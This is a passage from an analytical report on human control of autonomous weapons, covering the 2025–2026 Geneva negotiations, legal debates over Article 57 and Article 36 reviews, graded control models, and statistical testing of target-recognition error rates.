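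The directive also contains some firmer requirements. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions and minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them, although the deputy defence secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need. These requirements are departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change them without asking Congress or another government.

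Britain has used a third formula, "context-appropriate human involvement". The 2025 drafts in Geneva used "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and in September delegates were still arguing about what that meant, according to *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The expert group's December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), recorded only provisional agreement, on the understanding that no part had consensus until the whole text did.

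Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes a consultation the following January at which one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that does not allow for meaningful or context-appropriate human control. That would make the standard a test of the weapon itself. Most of the other wordings regulate how people use a weapon, so the same system might meet the standard over an empty sea but not over a town.

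The group's final text of September 2026 requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. He summarised the text a week later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text also specifies how people exercise such control and judgment, and calls for measures against risk over the weapon's whole life. Read strictly, the phrase applies "human" only to judgment, so a government might argue that software safeguards count as control.

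The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of a session on the day before the group adopted its report, shows how the negotiators arrived at such language. The chair deleted one much-disputed paragraph. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that already bind states. Another paragraph had required an understanding of the weapon. The chair changed it to require only that the weapon's effects can be understood, because nobody can guarantee that a person has understood something. He moved the paragraphs on the role of the human from the open discussion to an informal meeting that night.

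The table applies the three main wordings to the rocket-launcher search. The answers are interpretations, because none of the wordings mentions such a case.

| Wording | The search could go ahead if | The search could not go ahead if |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, with Roff and Moyes's elements | The commander knows how often the software mistakes lorries for launchers, has current information about traffic, and will answer for the result | The commander relies on stale information, or activates the system without understanding it |
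| Appropriate levels of human judgment (United States) | The system has passed testing and any required review, and the commander has made a considered choice of place, time and purpose | The system cannot keep to the area and hour that the commander intended, or its failures are too frequent |
| Control and human judgment (expert group, 2026) | The people in charge exercise enough control and judgment to comply with the law of war, and can understand the likely effects | The form of control chosen cannot secure compliance, or nobody could understand what the system is likely to do |

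None of these wordings expressly requires a person to approve each strike, although most Americans in the polls wanted that requirement. For a careful commander, the wordings differ less than the diplomatic quarrel suggests. They differ more for a careless one, because Roff and Moyes's version depends on what the particular user knew, while the American wording relies heavily on the design of the weapon and the approval process.

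A commander could also satisfy all three and still break the law. On the assumed figures, the system would on average strike about two launchers and two civilian lorries. A commander who knows and accepts this before activating the system has a good deal of control over the attack. The problem is the attack itself, which the rules on verification and proportionality govern regardless of the standard of control.

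### Whether the law already requires human control

No treaty in force requires human control of autonomous weapons. The ICRC nonetheless derives such a requirement from the rules on attacks. It starts from the fact that the law of war addresses people. Article 57 gives the duties of verification and proportionality to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which cannot include a machine. The duties also call for judgments that depend on context and values. A sensor cannot measure whether the deaths of two lorry drivers would be "excessive" in relation to the destruction of a launcher. The ICRC therefore concludes that people must make the legal assessments themselves and cannot hand this responsibility to a weapon or a computer program.

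The first part of the argument is hard to dispute. If the system hits a lorry, the legal question will be what the commander and the staff did. But it doesn't follow that a person with a duty must personally carry out every task involved in meeting it. Commanders already rely on software to estimate blast damage and on radar to tell one aircraft from another. The ICRC must also show that deciding that an object is a lawful target, and that a given amount of harm is acceptable, is a different kind of task from these. That claim is much more convincing for judging proportionality than for recognising a rocket launcher.

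The American military lawyer Eric Talbot Jensen rejected the inference in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). He reads Article 57 as setting the result an attacker must achieve without specifying who or what must make the decision. If a machine can distinguish soldiers from civilians as the law demands, he argues, the law does not forbid leaving target selection to it. On this reading, the words "those who plan or decide" identify who is responsible but do not prescribe how they must reach their decision.

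Other parts of the article give this reading some support. The duty to cancel applies when "it becomes apparent" that an attack is unlawful, and the text does not specify to whom. Software that recognises a school bus and aborts the strike would seem to do what the provision requires.

The duty to verify targets is a duty of effort, not of result. That effort includes finding out whether the weapon is good enough for the place where it will operate, and only people can be at fault for not finding out. Courts also judge proportionality from the standpoint of a person. In the *Galić* case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected. The same test can be used on a machine's output, but a person has to apply it.

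In 2023, Laura Bruun, Marta Bo and Netta Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described the range of positions between these views. In the middle position, a machine may do some tasks, such as matching shapes or counting vehicles, as long as people make the value judgments and can reasonably foresee what the weapon will do. A commander would have to know enough about the system and the area to judge the attack as a whole, but would not have to approve each strike.

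This fits the existing law better than either alternative. It explains why governments have accepted the Phalanx for more than four decades although no operator approves its individual engagements. The crew can foresee quite well what will approach their ship at high speed. It also explains what is wrong with the rocket-launcher search if the commander has no idea how many lorries are in the area. The commander cannot make the proportionality judgment in advance, and the system does not make it later.

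The middle position does not quantify "reasonably foresee", so it will not settle many disputes on its own. Suppose the commander knows there will be about two wrongful strikes per hour but not where. An ICRC lawyer could say that this is a statistic, not an assessment of an attack. A lawyer on Jensen's side could reply that a gunner shelling a trench does not know where every splinter will fall either. The analogy is imperfect because the gunner has at least identified the trench.

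The consensus text of September 2026 is some evidence that a requirement of human control may have become customary law, since even states that oppose a treaty agreed to it, but several of those states limited what they had agreed to. According to a UN transcript, Turkey told the group that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control. The transcript also records Portugal's statement that the delegates were "not codifying or developing new international law" and France's that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

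According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate described human control as an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state. With so much left to each state, there is general agreement on the wording but hardly any on a rule. Existing law probably requires that people remain able to carry out their own duties under Article 57. Any more specific standard would have to come from new law.

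### If machines made fewer mistakes

The most obvious justification for new law, that machines make more mistakes than people, might stop being true as software improves. Suppose that software mistook one lorry in a thousand for a launcher, while human crews watching the same area mistook five. If there were 200 lorries on the road in each search, then over ten searches the software would strike about two lorries and the crews about ten. Under a rule that kept the decision with the crews, about eight more lorries would be hit, and their drivers might be killed.

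The international lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that there would still be good reason to insist on human control. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, also an international lawyer, argues against treating being human as a qualification for controlling targeting. The dispute depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

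One premise is that we want more from soldiers than obedience to the law. The law of war is permissive. For example, enemy soldiers who run away without surrendering remain lawful targets, so a pilot who sees a launcher's crew abandon their vehicle and flee across a field may legally kill them. The pilot may also let them go, but a weapon that complies perfectly with the law will attack unless someone has programmed it not to. Replacing people with such weapons could therefore make war more lethal even if no one breaks the law.

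Heller replies that this argument compares machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and is free of hatred and fear. Decades of psychological research have found that real soldiers see what they expect to see, and become less careful when they are exhausted or when friends have just died. The capacity that lets one pilot spare the fleeing crew also lets another take revenge on them. We would need to know which happens more often, and there is no reason to assume that mercy is more common.

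A supporter of autonomous weapons can add that armies could program restraint, but this works only for situations that the commander has thought of. For example, the commander could forbid the system to strike a launcher if anyone is running away from it. Much of the value of mercy lies in situations that nobody thought of, so the advocates of human control have the stronger argument here.

Another argument is that a person deserves to have another human weigh the decision to kill them. Lawyers who speak of dignity usually mean this, not that death by machine is more painful or humiliating. Heller addresses a demanding version, in which killing is acceptable only if the combatant risks something and suffers psychologically for it. He doubts that human soldiers meet these conditions. The milder version is also hard to square with ordinary warfare, because an artillery crew firing at coordinates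 twenty kilometres away does not consider anyone there as an individual, and few lawyers think this alone makes artillery unlawful. If the dignity argument is right, it probably applies to a good deal more than autonomous weapons.

A more practical ground is that copies of one program may all make the same mistakes, whereas tired drone operators make different ones. If the enemy starts to move supplies in lorries with tubular frames, or a new model of fire engine arrives, the error rate could rise everywhere at once, and the average from last year's tests would not reflect the change. However, engineers can correct a program in every weapon once somebody notices the problem, while nobody can correct human nature in the same way.

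The comparison also depends on what the human does. If a crew replaces the software, the crew's errors replace the software's, and eight more lorries are hit. If a person can only refuse strikes that the software proposes, the number of lorries hit cannot go up. But the person will sometimes refuse a strike on a real launcher, or take so long that it drives away, and the rockets it then fires may kill civilians on the other side. The argument from better machines is therefore strong against rules that exclude the machine, but rather weaker against rules that add a human veto where there is time for one.

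Finally, someone has to establish that the machine is better, and at present that would usually be the armed force that wants to use it, relying on secret tests in conditions it chose. A general requirement of human control is a crude answer to this problem, but it does not depend on trusting the attacker's figures. If independent reviewers could check performance in the places where a weapon operates, the case for an absolute requirement would be much weaker for weapons that target objects like launchers and radars. It would remain stronger for weapons that target people, where the lawfulness of an attack can depend on intentions, such as whether a soldier is trying to surrender.

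### Degrees of control, and human command

All this suggests that one fixed amount of control will be wrong for many weapons. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini built a graded model for this reason in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). In their account, human control has three jobs. It catches failures, it makes sure that somebody is accountable, and it keeps decisions about life with moral agents. How much control those jobs require depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. They use a scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

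1. A person deliberates about the target and starts the attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target, and a person must approve before it attacks.
4. Software selects the target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

The first two levels are the default. Lower levels of control are acceptable only as exceptions that states have agreed on. A defensive gun like the Phalanx, with an operator who can veto, is the obvious candidate. The rocket-launcher search is at the fifth level, over land full of civilian traffic. It would be unlawful under this model unless states had agreed on an exception for it, which seems unlikely.

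The model has a great advantage over a bare adjective such as "meaningful" because it requires whoever wants less control to justify it. It also lets governments restrict more dangerous weapons without banning the Phalanx. But its levels have the same weakness as the "loop" labels, because they describe who acts in what order but not how carefully. Some sensible arrangements also do not fit a single level. For example, the mine-clearing submarine that most of the Australian respondents chose moves between levels during one mission, because it acts alone when its confidence is high and requests human input when it is not.

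Another proposal, from the Australian philosopher Kate Devitt, replaces "control" with "meaningful human command". She compares it to the documents in which patients set out what doctors may do once the patients can no longer decide for themselves. Before the operation, a commander would specify in detail what the system may do, under which conditions and until when. The commander could deliberate properly at that stage, unlike an operator with four seconds to press a button.

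This accurately describes the control people have over weapons that act faster than they can. It also fits military organisation, in which commanders are responsible for subordinates without directing their every action. But the comparison with subordinates is imperfect, because a corporal who was told to expect rocket launchers and finds a column of refugees can recognise that the order no longer makes sense. An advance directive helps only if it covers that situation, or at least tells the system to stop when the scene looks unfamiliar. Every lawful military operation also has a commander already, so a requirement of "human command" could easily end up permitting everything. It needs the same supporting details as "meaningful human control", including the limits on area, time and targets that the ICRC wants to make binding.

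### The Review Conference of November 2026

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had a chance to turn these ideas into law when they met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The expert group had produced its text in 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and had recommended that the conference endorse it and decide what to do next. Austria had complained that a few delegations forced through fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting. Austria still wanted the surviving text to be the basis for negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty under the convention.

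In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, of which 66 were parties to the convention. Midway through the conference the coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same states as "supporting or open to negotiating" one, which is a looser test than the headline implies. There was still a clear majority, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which argued that governments had not designed the existing law of war for automated targeting decisions.

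The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons, and also raised procedural objections. Either country could block a decision under the convention's consensus rule.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article whose author clearly wanted a treaty, gives the most detailed account of how the proposal was weakened. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. Early in the week, a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative words were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disagreement. Delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol".

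Delegates also disagreed about whether a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" the law that already exists, with new rules only "where necessary". The ICRC and Jensen disagreed about the same issue. If existing law already requires human control, a treaty would only have to write that requirement down; otherwise, it would impose a new one on armed forces that already have the weapons. A government may support codification while believing that existing law requires very little human control.

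The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that the talks ran past their deadline on the Friday, with negotiators considering a non-binding deal. Løvold describes a series of concessions during the night. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

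The conference mandated the expert group to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The group will draft provisions and recommend whether they should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will decide only after the drafting ends. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can regulate. He and the Swiss foreign ministry called the compromise a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

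Three days before the conference ended, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". It later regretted that they had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate for negotiating binding rules (ICRC, 2026). Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" thirteen years ago, but states have not yet made it a binding standard.

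The new mandate improves slightly on the previous one, since the group is now supposed to produce the instrument rather than formulate "elements of an instrument". But the consensus rule still applies, so the United States or Russia can stop the draft from becoming binding, and what happened to the September text gives them little reason to expect a penalty.

Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did so, concluding separate treaties outside the same convention in 1997 and 2008, without the United States or Russia. Russia has said that taking autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive. A separate treaty could define human control much more strictly, because the states that object to a strict definition would not take part in the negotiations. But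 it would not bind those states, which include some of the countries most likely to use the weapons.

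## Designing and reviewing a weapon so that it can be controlled

Even if states agree on a standard of human control, someone will have to decide whether a particular weapon meets it. Ideally, reviewers do this before armed forces field the weapon, because a commander cannot add a geographic boundary or a stop function that the engineers left out. Reviewers therefore need properties they can check in a design, a test report or a training manual. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have proposed several sets of such properties.

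### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it can respond to reasons and is their own. A phobia can stop someone from responding to reasons, and a brainwashed person may respond to reasons that are not really theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both conditions accordingly.

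The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The system must answer correctly in the actual case and be disposed to answer correctly if the facts were different. If the system in the rocket-launcher example strikes a launcher, it satisfies tracking only if it would have held fire had the object been a lorry, whether on a dirt track or on tarmac. Its behaviour would also have to change if the commander's reasons changed, for example because of a ceasefire.

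Software can do well in a test and still fail this condition. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had been taken in winter. In a much-repeated and possibly apocryphal story, a program sorted enemy tanks from friendly ones by how cloudy the sky was. If every launcher in the training images stood on bare earth and every lorry on a road, the launcher software might have learned to recognise bare earth rather than launchers.

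The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system underst and its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know that the software confuses lorries with launchers in fog, but assume that the commander will deal with it. The commander accepts responsibility for the strikes but does not know about the problem. The system fails the condition because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, even though no one meant any harm.

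The decision that makes someone responsible for harm may come well before the harm itself. A driver too drunk to steer is still responsible for a crash because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander who cannot influence a weapon in flight may be responsible for launching it without checking what it would do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer from this that designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

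As with the diplomatic wordings, a commander could satisfy both conditions and still launch an unlawful attack, so reviewers must apply the law of war separately. They also need to decide what level of reliability is enough, and the theory gives no figure.

### Four properties for engineers

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. Its examples are self-driving cars and hiring software, so the applications to the launcher search below are this report's interpretations.

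1. The system has an explicit operating domain and stays within it. The domain covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. The launcher system may be able to search a town, but its domain could exclude towns, and engineers could enforce this with geofencing, which keeps an aircraft inside a mapped boundary.
2. People and software have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. If the commander thinks "rocket launcher" and the software looks for a long vehicle with raised tubes, the two are compatible only as long as nothing else in the area fits that description.
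3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should carry more responsibility than their authority allows, or more authority than they are able to use. An officer who must answer for every strike but loses the data link behind each hill does not meet this requirement.
4. Explicit links connect the system's actions to decisions by people who knew they were responsible. After a strike on a lorry, an investigator should be able to find the software version, the person who approved the target profile and the officer who chose the area.

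The third property is particularly useful against token control, because it rules out giving an operator a formal veto without the time or information to use it. The first is hard to enforce in a weapon, because software can check its coordinates against a map but has to detect nearby civilians with the same imperfect sensors that identify the targets. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundaries of the domain to remain blurred, and want people to decide when a system should depart from them. They regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient.

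### Controls that have to exist before a commander can use them

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, surveyed official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021, and arranged their demands in the order a commander would meet them. The commander first needs to be aware of the weapon, its surroundings and how they interact, including how the enemy might interfere. The next step is "weaponeering", the decision whether to use the weapon. A commander who decides to use it can then exercise context control by adjusting its settings, limiting its area and running time, or supervising it over a data link. Kwik treats predictability and accountability as results of doing all this properly.

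The scheme covers only the operational phase, but reviewers can use it to check whether the manufacturer has supplied the information or setting needed for each decision the commander will face. If a lawful attack would require a setting that the weapon lacks, the commander's only option is to reject the weapon.

Kwik also reports a suggestion that tighter limits can make up for a poor understanding of the system. This works for crude limits, such as confining a weapon to an empty patch of sea. The suggestion is much less convincing for the launcher search, because a commander who does not know that the software fails in fog has no reason to forbid using it then.

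*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), distinguishes controls on the weapon, on its environment and on the interaction between human and machine. Controls on the weapon include limits on target types, area, running time and munitions, as well as fail-safe mechanisms. Controls on the environment include exclusion zones, physical barriers and warnings. Controls on human-machine interaction include supervision, vetoes and remote deactivation.

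The study drew on a workshop where experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. It found that no single combination of controls suited all of them. When one kind of control is weak, the others have to be stronger. In the launcher search, the commander cannot close roads behind enemy lines to civilian traffic, and so has little control over the environment. The enemy may also jam the data link. A design whose only safeguard is that link should therefore fail review, even if the operator's screen is very good.

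Boulanin and colleagues think that some weapons aimed at objects could operate without live supervision in narrow circumstances. They expect weapons aimed at people to always need supervision, or even direct human control, because a person can surrender or be wounded at any moment.

### What the schemes have in common and what they do not measure

The vocabularies differ more than the demands.

| What a reviewer checks | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Kwik | Boulanin and colleagues |
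|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on where, when and against what the weapon works | Explicit operating domain | Context control | Controls on the weapon and the environment |
| What people know about the weapon and the place | Compatible representations | Awareness | Reasonable certainty about effects |
| Power to refuse, adjust or stop | Ability and authority that match responsibility | Weaponeering and context control | Human-machine controls |
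| A connection from the outcome back to a person | Explicit links to human decisions | Accountability | Human judgement and intent in each attack |

Under all three schemes, an operator's mere presence does not amount to control, and much of the control comes from choices made before activation. The schemes differ on live supervision. Kwik found some sources that consider a data link essential and others that firmly deny that it is, and left the question open.

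None of the schemes measures how much control people have. Suppose one design mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher but accepts no commands after launch. Another mistakes one in a hundred but shows each match to an operator for ten seconds. Reviewers could describe both designs fully using the table and still not know which gives people more control. A common scale seems unlikely soon, since *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) still finds no universally accepted definition of the standard. But reviewers can measure the weapon's error rate, and the law already gives them an occasion to ask for it.

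### A legal review, step by step

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes this duty as arguably also customary law, which would extend it to the United States. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the Protocol does not require it to publish the result.

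*Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), by the campaign group Article 36, proposes questions for reviewers and notes that a review can only apply existing law. Reviewers cannot reject a weapon solely for leaving too little human control unless a rule requires that control. The group therefore wants a treaty to require human control, with national reviews as one way to carry out the obligation. Some governments reply that the reviews are enough by themselves. Reviewers can do a good deal under present law, because a weapon that its users cannot direct at military objectives is already unlawful.

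A thorough review of the launcher system would begin with an intended use specific enough to test, such as "finding rocket launchers in open country for up to an hour" rather than "support for land operations". Reviewers also have to establish which components count as part of the weapon, since its sensors, software and munitions may be in different places. If an armed drone that once took orders from a pilot now takes them from a separate computer, Article 36 would require a new review of the drone and computer together, even though the drone itself has not changed.

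Next, reviewers examine the target profile. They need to know which military objects fit it and which other objects do too, such as cranes, fire engines or lorries carrying pipes. Their findings determine what the tests should include.

Reviewers should examine the test conditions at least as closely as the results. They should ask about the terrain, season, weather and flying height, how many models of lorry were used, and whether the software had been trained on those lorries. They should also ask who chose the conditions, because a manufacturer has an interest in easy ones.

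A single accuracy figure is of little use for judging errors because it changes with the mix of vehicles in the test. At the assumed rates, the software correctly matches 95% of launchers and wrongly matches 1% of lorries. It would be right about 97% of the time in a test with 100 launchers and 100 lorries, and about 99% of the time with 10 launchers and 990 lorries. Reviewers therefore need separate error rates for launchers and lorries. The number of lorries hit in a real search will also depend on how many the weapon encounters.

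The review should then settle what the user must be told. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place
- whether the mission calls for closer supervision
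- whether the staff could deactivate it at once
- whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over
- how well its operators are trained

This is a lot for one busy person to assess. Boulanin and colleagues say the user does not need to understand the code but must know enough to predict what the weapon will do in the circumstances and what could follow. For the launcher system, a short sheet might list both error rates, the known lookalikes, the available settings and the conditions in which nobody has tested it, which the manufacturer will probably be least willing to disclose.

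Finally, reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions. They might allow the launcher system only in daylight, in open country, for up to an hour, and with a recent traffic count. They could also require a minimum crew. Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula of one person per vehicle, one per payload and one extra safety officer, so a single aircraft with one payload would need three people. Engineers can build some conditions into the weapon, for example by making it shut down after an hour. A rule about the age of the traffic count depends on training and discipline, and hurried staff can ignore it.

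### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the manufacturer reports that the software was tested on 300 civilian lorries and mistook none of them for a launcher. The error rate may still be above zero, because a system with a small error rate will often make no mistakes in 300 encounters.

If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* encounters without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, we look for the error rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

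(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Lorries encountered without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

A run of 300 trials without an error thus supports an error rate below 1%, and a rate below 0.1% requires 3,000. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were 1%, only about one such run in twenty would be free of errors. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this weapon's rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what we knew before the test.

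One false match in 300 encounters would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%. With three, the best estimate is 1%, the rate assumed for the launcher system. A cautious commander who had only this test would allow for around five false matches among 200 lorries, rather than the two implied by the best estimate.

The calculation requires independent trials. Suppose the 300 encounters were 30 passes over each of 10 lorries, and that the software's mistakes depend mainly on the model of lorry. The test then provides little more information than 10 trials, for which the exact upper bound is about 26%. Consecutive video frames of one vehicle are even less independent. The bound also fails if engineers correct the software after each mistake and repeat the same test until the software makes none, because they have then fitted the software to the test.

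Simulation can supply many test cases cheaply, but testing on a million simulated lorries bounds the error rate only in the simulator. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that any simulation can fully reproduce the conditions of battle, or that any dataset can capture every aspect of them. Simulated tests are still useful for finding failures, since one realistic case in which the software strikes a school bus is reason enough to investigate.

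### Why the bound lapses in new conditions

The rule of three applies only to encounters like those in the test. If the army tested the system on dry roads in summer, the result is very weak evidence of how the system will perform in snow. The software may have relied on a feature that distinguished launchers from lorries only in summer, as the wolf classifier relied on snow.

The effect can be large even when the new conditions are fairly rare. Suppose the software misidentifies 0.1% of lorries in clear weather but 10% in fog, and a fifth of encounters take place in fog. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the rate in clear weather. Testing only in clear weather would not have revealed this, however many tests were run.

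If reviewers ask for separate tests in each set of conditions, the number of encounters needed grows quickly. Three types of terrain and four types of weather make twelve combinations, and supporting an error rate below 0.1% in each would take 36,000 error-free encounters in total. Restricting the approval to the conditions that the army has tested will usually be cheaper, which is a practical reason to define an explicit operating domain, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend.

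Deception is a harder problem than fog, because an enemy can deliberately choose changes that fool the software. An enemy who discovers that a tarpaulin over the tubes hides a launcher will cover every launcher. One who wants the attacker to waste munitions, or to be blamed for killing civilians, could make ordinary lorries look like launchers. The error rate for the altered vehicles could approach 100% even if the test result was accurate for unaltered ones. Reviewers can ask a separate team to try to fool the software, but if that team fails, another team, or the same team with more time, might still succeed.

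### Software updates and systems that keep learning

A new version of the software raises the same problem, since the 3,000 clean encounters are evidence about the old version. Article 36 considers further evaluation necessary whenever the configuration of sensors and computing changes. A reasonable rule would require a full new review if an update affects the target profile, the sensors, the matching software, the limits on area and time, or the means of stopping the weapon. For other changes, such as a correction to a menu, engineers could document why the change affects none of these.

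If reviewers keep the sensor recordings from the original trials, they can also retest the new version on the same 3,000 lorries within hours. The result is a valid bound for the new version only if the developers have not used those recordings to improve it, so reviewers should keep the recordings secret from them. The recordings are also less useful if the update changes how the aircraft flies, because its sensors would then record the lorries from different angles.

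A change of purpose can call for a new review even when the software stays the same, because an approval for the original purpose does not cover the later one. Assaad and Dorsey describe how Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video and acquired targeting functions after operators experimented with it.

Some systems keep learning after they are fielded. This may make them better at recognising local vehicles, but any test covers only the version that existed at the time. Two identical weapons could behave differently after a month in different areas. A weapon that learns from its own strikes might also reinforce its mistakes, for example by counting any burning lorry as a successful hit, even if it was the wrong target.

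Kwik treats learning in the field as a setting that a commander may leave off when predictability matters more than adaptability. The commander can do this only if the manufacturer has supplied the switch, which reviewers can check. For a weapon that applies force, reviewers could also require learning to stay off during attacks. The army would still collect data from operations, but engineers would retrain the software at a base and test the new version before anyone used it. The weapon would adapt more slowly, possibly against an enemy who changes tactics every week, but the version in use would have been tested.

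Assaad and Dorsey accept that learning systems may need continuous or repeated reviews. Freezing the software does not remove that need entirely, because the error rate can still rise when new models of vehicle appear.

### Lawful design, and weapons that pass review but escape control

Recent proposals try to build legal requirements into the whole life of a system. A research group at the standards association of the engineering organisation IEEE has drawn up a framework with nine stages, from a system's inception to its retirement, and five activities that continue throughout. According to Assaad and Dorsey, these activities are:

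- evaluating legal, ethical and policy concerns
- transferring responsibility and knowledge from one group of people to the next
- training people and fitting the system to them
- testing, monitoring, updating and maintaining the system
- assessing risks

The transfer of knowledge directly addresses the problem of tracing, since it is meant to ensure that the commander learns what the programmers know about fog. Assaad and Dorsey reduce the nine stages to planning, design, development and deployment. They want engineers to identify the legal obligations during planning, make the system explainable and auditable during design, test compliance during development, and train operators in both the technology and their legal accountability. They complain that developers of military AI, under pressure to deliver quickly, often skip the engineering discipline that is routine for conventional weapons.

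A more ambitious proposal is to check legal rules while the system is running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) would register AI systems as legal objects tied to an identifiable legal person, with machine-readable legal instruments that are evaluated whenever the system acts. Its definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons, and it discusses using a mission plan as one of these instruments.

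This could help with tracing, because the register would show who had authorised what, and it could enforce simple limits on area and time. It would do much less for tracking. A rule that permits strikes only on rocket launchers depends on the software to identify launchers correctly. If the software mistakes a lorry for one, the strike will still pass the legal check. The proposal is still unproven in practice, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question.

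A more general objection to all these schemes is that an armed force can complete every item on a checklist for a weapon that nobody controls in use. Assaad and Dorsey think that the Israeli decision-support systems Gospel and Lavender, for example, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. They see the problem less in the design of such systems than in their use, because they generate so many targets so quickly that proper checking becomes difficult.

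Something similar could happen with the launcher system. Reviewers might approve it on the assumption that an officer will study the traffic before each search. A year later, a brigade runs thirty searches a day and gives one officer two minutes to prepare each one. Every search stays within the approved limits on area and time, and the test report is still accurate, but the officer no longer knows enough to judge the attacks. Boulanin and colleagues anticipate this problem, insisting that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

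The objection is right about what a certificate can prove, but it does not justify abandoning reviews. A weapon without a time limit or a usable record of its strikes will be hard to control even for conscientious users, and a review can keep it out of service. Reviewers can also treat the pace of operations as part of the intended use. They could test the system with officers under a realistic workload, set a maximum number of searches per officer, and let the approval expire after a year unless the army hands over its strike records and traffic counts.

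## Verifying a target that the machine will pick out

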